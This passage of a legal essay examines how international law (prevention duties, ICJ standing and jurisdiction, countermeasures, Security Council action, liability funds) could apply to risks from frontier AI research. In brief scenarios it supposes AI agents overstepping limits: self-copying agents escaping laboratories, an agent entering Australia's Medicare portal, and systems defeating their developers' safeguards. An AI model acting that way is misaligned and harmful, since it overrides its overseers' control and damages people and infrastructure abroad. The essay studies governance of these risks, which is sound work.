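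Notification is more valuable for AI than for nuclear power because other states would depend much more on the host's willingness to tell them about an incident. Swedish instruments could detect fallout from a reactor more than a thousand kilometres away, but no instrument can show that someone has copied a model's weights or that a laboratory has briefly lost control of an agent. In a speech reproduced in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, the UN Secretary-General observed that AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace".

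### Whether to build and how to contain

The nuclear treaties suggest that each state may decide whether to build frontier AI models, but that how it contains serious risks to others is not its affair alone. Jianyun Huang takes a similar view in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). He accepts that states keep sovereign authority over domestic AI development, but argues that its effects across borders give other states a legitimate interest in how they regulate it. He proposes a treaty organisation modelled partly on the IAEA, with minimum safety standards for civilian AI. A legitimate interest is not yet a legal right, so his argument is stronger as a case for such a treaty than as an account of states' existing obligations.

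The division fits existing law better than either extreme. It is consistent with the Court's statement that a state may freely choose its economic system, and it explains why France could dam Lake Lanoux but had to return the water. The host state also benefits, because the obligation concerns risk and so allows it to build models as capable as it likes as long as it keeps its experiments secure.

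However, containing a frontier model may not be a separate step from building it. Engineers can design a reactor, surround it with concrete and calculate what would happen if the cooling failed. But nobody knows exactly what a frontier model will be able to do until the laboratory has trained it, and by then the model already exists. If the people who fear a loss of control are right, a sufficiently capable system might defeat every safeguard its developers had prepared. A duty to contain such a system would in practice be a duty not to build it, and the host would lose the choice that the divided answer leaves to it.

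States dealt with a milder version of this problem in the dispute over France's nuclear tests. Australia objected to the fallout, which atmospheric tests inevitably produce, so a duty to keep fallout out of Australia would have amounted to a ban on such tests. France could still have continued its nuclear weapons programme under that duty, and it did go on testing underground.

Much frontier AI research can be contained, much as nuclear tests can be conducted underground. A laboratory can train a model on computers with no internet connection, test its hacking skills on copies of real networks, and guard its weights closely. The distinction between building a system and containing it therefore holds for most such work, except when the experiment itself consists of taking the risk, such as releasing a self-copying agent onto the open internet to see how far it spreads. Forbidding that kind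 of experiment would barely limit the host state's freedom to develop AI.

The hard case is a model that might be uncontrollable however carefully the laboratory handles it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* is a useful precedent because it limits a state's choice to run a reactor. A party that finds an existing plant unsafe must urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If it cannot bring the plant up to standard, it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, though the timing may take account of the country's energy needs. A state can therefore remain free to use nuclear power and still have to close a particular reactor.

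By analogy, a host could pursue frontier AI research in general but might have to stop a training project that it could not adequately contain. The parties to the nuclear convention agreed to that condition in writing, but no state has done so for AI, so a complaining state would have to derive it from the duty of due diligence. It would also face a factual dispute, because AI researchers disagree about whether an uncontrollable model is likely at all, whereas nuclear regulators broadly agree on what makes a reactor unsafe. The host would make the first judgment, because only its officials and companies have access to the model. Other governments could challenge that judgment only with evidence that the host or the laboratory chose to share.

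## Who could enforce the duty, and with what remedies

Suppose a laboratory abroad is testing agents that can copy themselves between computers, and its government has never assessed what would happen if one escaped. Even if the duty of prevention covers such tests, another government that wants to stop them needs a right to complain, a court that can hear the complaint, enough proof, and a remedy that would help.

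### Who may complain

A state that has suffered damage is an injured state and may claim in its own name, as Kenya could if an escaped agent shut down its power grid. Standing is harder to establish before any damage occurs. When Costa Rica built a road without an assessment, Nicaragua could complain because it lay just across the river. An AI laboratory's location does not single out any state in this way, because its agents can reach Kenya as easily as Canada. The host state could therefore argue that it owed the assessment to no state in particular.

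That argument would fail if the obligation were *erga omnes*, meaning that a state owes it to all other states together. In 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed a case by Ethiopia and Liberia over South Africa's rule of what is now Namibia, because the two states had no legal interest of their own in the matter. But four years later it said that all states have a legal interest in certain obligations, such as the bans on genocide and slavery.

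Governments took a long time to use this idea in court. In 2022 the Court allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, although The Gambia had suffered no injury. Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria over torture in 2023. *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026) cites their case as a sign of how common such suits have become. But in both cases the applicants relied on a treaty that the respondent had joined.

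The International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that the customary duty to protect the climate is owed to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*), because all states have a common interest in "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". A state that has suffered no damage may therefore demand that another state stop a breach and, where appropriate, guarantee not to repeat it. It may also demand reparation for the victims, but not for itself.

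This holding applies to AI only in part. Computers have owners and are in some state's territory, so the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal affected Australia and did not damage a commons. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* finds no direct link between the opinion and cyber operations, but predicts that some states will use the opinion's reasoning to protect the environment from military activities in cyberspace. Using it to protect hospital computers would extend that reasoning much further.

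Loss of control is a better candidate for an *erga omnes* obligation. The Court relied on states' common interest, and every state has at least as strong an interest in its population's survival as in a stable climate. None of the Court's examples in 1970 involved a physical commons. A host state could reply that the Court has never found an *erga omnes* obligation just because a possible disaster was very large. But a court that had accepted that the duty covers loss of control would have little reason to let only some of the potential victims invoke it. And if an uncontrolled system could cause a nuclear accident that contaminated the atmosphere, the 2025 holding would support a claim about that part of the danger.

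### The need for consent

A right to complain does not give the International Court of Justice power to decide the case. The Court said so in its 1995 judgment on Portugal's claim against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia on East Timor's seabed. It accepted that the right of peoples to self-determination is owed to all states, but it could not rule on the claim without first judging the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction.

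A state can consent by a special agreement, as Canada and the United States did for the Trail arbitration, by a clause in a treaty, or by a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. The two main host states, the United States and China, have no such declaration in force. The United States announced in 1985 that it was ending its declaration, after the Court decided it could hear Nicaragua's case. Britain still accepts the Court's jurisdiction, with exceptions, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a claim about research there would have a better chance of being heard.

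A government that expects a claim can withdraw its declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. France did so in January 1974, while Australia's case about nuclear tests was pending. The withdrawal did not end that case, but it helps explain why New Zealand tried to reopen its own earlier case in 1995 rather than start a new one.

Papadaki reports that critics accused the Court of raising "false hopes" by saying too little about how difficult climate litigation would be. The criticism would apply even more strongly to AI litigation, because most AI research takes place in two countries that have not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction.

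### Asking for an advisory opinion

An advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly does not need the host state's consent. The climate opinion began in 2019 with law students in the Pacific, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*. They persuaded their governments, and Vanuatu then led a coalition of small island states. The Assembly adopted the request by consensus in March 2023, with support from more than 130 countries, according to United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024). Representatives of 96 states spoke at the hearings, and the judges delivered a unanimous opinion in July 2025.

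The Court took almost 28 months to answer, which is a long time in AI development. It can work faster, as it did in 2004, when it gave its opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory seven months after the Assembly asked.

On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution that welcomed the climate opinion and called on states to comply with the obligations identified in it. The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General for a report in 2027 on ways to improve compliance, and put the subject on its agenda for 2028.

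Northeastern University School of Law argues that the vote matters because states accepted the Court's reading of the law when they could have rejected it. That is fair, since four-fifths of the states taking part voted in favour, and the vote is much better evidence of *opinio juris* than the Assembly's divided vote on AI in November. But the opponents included some of the largest producers of fossil fuels. An endorsement from states without AI laboratories would have a similar weakness if the main states hosting those laboratories voted against it.

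As of early December 2026, no government or campaign appears to have publicly proposed asking the Court about AI. The nearest proposal is for a special session of the General Assembly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A group working for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which is made up of former Assembly presidents, recommended the session, according to the Millennium Project (2026), a think tank on the future. Such a session could request an opinion from the Court, but it could just as easily end in another declaration. If the Court were asked, lawyers could rely on the duty that Druzin and colleagues derive from precaution and the right to life.

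The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion without consensus. In 1994 it voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the Court about the legality of using nuclear weapons, although most of the nuclear powers were opposed. The Court is also less likely to refuse a request from the Assembly than one from a specialised agency. It refused to answer a similar question from the World Health Organization because the legality of using nuclear weapons lay outside the agency's work.

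The question would be hard to draft. The Assembly had asked about the consequences for states that harm the climate, particularly with regard to small islands. The judges answered in terms that applied to all states and said that vulnerable states are in principle entitled to the same remedies as others. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf objected that they had in effect rewritten the question. The judges might also give a general answer to a question aimed at the states that host frontier laboratories.

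The greater danger for the states requesting the opinion is an unfavourable answer. If the Court said that the duty of prevention covers only environmental harm, host states could cite the opinion for decades. A cautious coalition would therefore ask in general terms what international law requires of states when AI developed on their territory may seriously harm others. This would leave the judges free to rely on *Corfu Channel*, human rights or environmental law.

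### Proving the breach and the damage

The Trail tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, a standard for how sure the judges must be of a fact. In the climate opinion, the Court required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage, a standard for how closely the two must be connected before the responsible state has to pay. Because the first standard concerns proof and the second causation, they can't be ranked by strictness, though lawyers sometimes compare them that way.

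In the Trail Smelter arbitration, injury was part of the rule itself, so American farmers who could not prove damage had no case. Under the Court's climate opinion, causation matters only for reparation. The complaining state in the AI dispute could therefore, without proving any loss, win a declaration that the host should have assessed the experiment.

Compensation is much harder to obtain for a failure to prevent harm. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no money because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have averted the killings. If an AI agent escaped from one state and disabled hospitals in another, the injured state would face the same problem. It would have to show that proper supervision would have prevented the escape, and the host state could answer that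 even a careful regulator would have missed the flaw that allowed it.

In the climate proceedings, the Court separated the question of whether climate change caused a particular event from the question of how far a particular state caused the resulting damage. Science can often answer the first, but the second depends on the facts of each claim. The Court rejected some governments' argument that causation was impossible to prove for a problem with so many sources, and it also rejected others' argument that judges should presume causation.

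The same division works for AI, but the difficulties are different. Records of an agent's actions may show which laboratory it came from and what it did, which is better evidence than climate scientists have about a single flood. But the laboratory holds those records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own past runs, and a less candid company might not have looked. When a terrorist uses a model's advice to grow a pathogen, the difficulty is instead that he might have succeeded without the advice.

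#### Harm with several contributing states

An AI agent might escape from a laboratory in one country, run for a week on rented computers in a second, and attack a hospital in a third. Under the climate opinion, the third state may sue either of the other two without suing both. Each is responsible for its own failure, the first for supervising the laboratory poorly and the second for ignoring warnings about the computers.

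The amount each state would pay is less certain. In its 2022 judgment on Uganda's war in the Congo, the Court said that one contributor may sometimes have to repair all the damage, while in other cases the judges should divide responsibility among the contributors. Suppose the attack costs $100 million, of which $60 million comes after the second state received a warning and did nothing. The first state's failure contributed to the whole loss, but it would be hard to hold the second liable for more than $60 million.

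Responsibility for climate damage is in one way easier to divide, because the Court found that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to emissions. There is no comparable measure for AI risk. If several states let their laboratories race one another and one laboratory loses control of a model, the other states may have added to the pressure in ways a court could not measure. A claim would probably succeed only against the state whose laboratory built the model.

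### What a court could order

The most useful remedy is cessation, which requires a state to stop a continuing breach even if it has caused no damage. The International Court of Justice said that cessation may require a state to revoke laws, administrative decisions or other measures that amount to the breach. A state that hosts AI laboratories might have to withdraw permission for an experiment that nobody had assessed, or give its regulator the power to inspect the laboratories. The state could usually choose how to comply, so a court would be unlikely to order it to close a laboratory that it could make safe.

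A court can also require assurances and guarantees of non-repetition if the circumstances call for them. For example, a host might promise to assess all future tests of self-copying agents. Courts do not grant such requests automatically. Nicaragua asked for an order requiring Costa Rica to assess its future projects, and the judges refused.

Because a judgment takes years, interim orders could matter more than the final ruling. The Court can order a state to refrain from the disputed conduct while a case continues if there is an urgent risk of irreparable damage to the rights in dispute. France ignored such an order in 1973, when lawyers still disagreed about whether these orders were binding. The Court held in 2001 that they are. But it will not issue one unless it appears to have jurisdiction, so the need for consent is an obstacle here too.

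Reparation should wipe out the consequences of the wrongful act as far as possible. It can take the form of restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation, or satisfaction, such as an apology or a court's declaration that the state acted unlawfully. A company can rebuild a hospital's computer system after an attack, and its government can pay for the work, but nobody can restore the secrecy of model weights once criminals have copied them.

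Courts have also awarded modest sums compared with what states claimed. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million from Nicaragua for environmental damage and related costs in a disputed border area, and in 2018 the Court awarded it less than $380,000. The Congo claimed more than $11 billion from Uganda and received $325 million. The judges set part of that amount as global sums because exact proof was missing. The Costa Rican award did cover some of the cost of monitoring the damage, which would help a state in Australia's position.

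Reparation would be close to meaningless after a worldwide disaster, because the responsible state's economy would be in ruins along with everyone else's. Even a smaller catastrophe could cause more damage than any state can pay for. The prospect of owing huge reparations may make a government more careful, but only if it expects to survive the disaster.

A state that wins a judgment may also be unable to enforce it. The Charter allows it to turn to the Security Council, but when Nicaragua did so in October 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the judgment against it. The United States never paid compensation, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

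### Countermeasures

A state can apply pressure itself if no court can hear its case. It may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as recalling its ambassador or cutting voluntary aid. It may also take countermeasures, which would normally be illegal but which the law excuses because the other state broke its obligations first. For example, if the complaining state had promised by treaty to admit the host's software without tariffs, it could suspend that promise until the host began to supervise its laboratories. Countermeasures may be coercive as long as they aim only at compliance, because the rule of non-intervention does not protect a refusal to meet a legal duty.

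The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility:

- The other state must actually have broken an obligation owed to the state that reacts.
- The injured state must first call on it to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The measures must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
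- They must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- They must be in proportion to the injury and end once the other state complies.

A state that misjudges any of this commits a wrong of its own. Hungary broke its treaty with Czechoslovakia by abandoning work on the Danube dams, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The Court held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate.

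Proportionality is the hardest condition to apply to AI. According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, countermeasures must be commensurate with "the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. If the host has failed to assess a potentially catastrophic experiment but nobody has been hurt, the injury so far is small, though the danger may be enormous. Because the gravity of the breach counts, a state could argue that neglecting a catastrophic risk is a grave breach in itself. But a government that responded as though the catastrophe had already happened would take a considerable legal risk, particularly while the duty remains disputed for AI.

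The reversibility requirement rules out most sabotage. Temporarily blocking a laboratory's connection to foreign networks might meet it, but destroying the laboratory's chips would not. A government that believed disaster was imminent could instead plead necessity, which does not require a breach by the other state. Necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. But it does not excuse armed attack, and a state would struggle to prove that a peril was imminent if experts disagreed about whether it existed.

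The law is unsettled on whether states that have suffered no injury may take countermeasures over a breach of an *erga omnes* obligation. The 2001 articles refer only to "lawful measures" by such states, without specifying whether these include countermeasures. Many governments froze Russian central bank assets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although few were direct victims, and this practice supports a wider right. The question matters for AI because a small state acting alone can withhold little that the United States or China would miss. The Netherlands is an exception because the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

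### The Security Council and the veto

Unlike any court, the Security Council can both order a state to stop and impose sanctions if it refuses. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which Iran regarded as its right, and then imposed sanctions. The Council could treat a dangerous AI project the same way, whether or not customary international law forbade it.

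The UN Security Council could also require every state to secure model weights. It set a precedent in 2004, when it required all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups.

Britain organised the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026 France convened the first one specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports France's argument that AI falls within the Council's work because it spreads dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global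 governance".

A binding Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China both have a veto, so neither will face sanctions over its own laboratories. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The Council could therefore realistically enforce the duty only against other states, such as one that hosted a reckless developer after the leading states had tightened their rules. That would be useful, but it would not cover most frontier research.

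The UN can still respond after a veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto, and the state that cast it has to expect questions. The Assembly could also recommend sanctions, which governments could adopt or ignore.

### Compensation without a breach

A host state that takes every reasonable precaution but still fails to prevent an accident has not breached its duty of due diligence. It therefore owes no reparation, even if people abroad die. The Court did not address this problem in 2025 because the Assembly had asked only about breaches.

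The International Law Commission began work in 1978 on liability for harm caused by lawful activities. Pemmaraju recounts that Julio Barbosa first proposed making states strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. Critics objected that the activities were lawful, and developing countries worried about answering for foreign companies whose risks they could not assess. These countries had in mind the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India, at a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Barbosa then moved strict liability to the company running the activity and left the state responsible only for its own lack of care.

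The International Law Commission's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) kept that division. States should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, normally from the operator and without having to prove fault. They should also require operators to carry insurance or other financial security, and ensure that more money is available if that is not enough. These recommendations are not binding and, like the 2001 articles, are limited to physical consequences, so a blackout caused by software would probably fall outside them.

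The Space Liability Convention of 1972 goes further and binds its parties. A state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground from a space object that it launches or that someone else launches from its territory, even if a private company owns the object and nobody was careless. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million without admitting liability.

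The convention is an encouraging precedent because the two leading space powers accepted strict liability during the Cold War. They had reasons that also apply to AI. Few states were launching objects into space, people on the ground could not protect themselves, and proving negligence inside a secret programme would have been almost impossible. But debris is easy to identify, and the likely damage was small enough to pay for. Governments would find it much harder to agree on what counts as damage by an AI system, or to accept unlimited liability for it.

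Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to civil nuclear power for a model instead. The nuclear conventions direct all claims to the reactor's operator, whoever was at fault, and share the cost in layers. Under the Paris Convention, as Tran describes it, the operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the state at least €500 million and the other parties together at least €300 million. Tran also considers the no-fault fund for people in poorer countries injured by COVID-19 vaccines, which let them seek compensation without suing a foreign manufacturer.

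Tran draws four elements for AI from these schemes: strict liability, pooled compensation funds, a single party to whom victims direct their claims, and risk-sharing between countries. Tran deliberately does not design an institution, and warns that public money could cover losses while companies kept the profits, and that rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement difficult.

Tran's strongest doubt is about whom to hold liable, because a large firm may build a model, a small one may adapt it and a third may use it. This problem is serious for products but less so for frontier research, because an unreleased model that escapes from a test usually has one developer, which is large and easy to identify. A treaty limited to research accidents could therefore avoid much of the difficulty.

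The sums are a bigger weakness, because the three Paris layers total €1.5 billion, which would cover the losses from many hospital outages but not from a pandemic. Nuclear insurers have a rough idea of what a reactor accident involves, whereas nobody can yet reliably estimate the cost of the worst AI accidents. A fund would be most useful for the moderate harms that agents have already shown they can cause, and it would let victims abroad recover their losses without having to prove that a foreign government had been careless.
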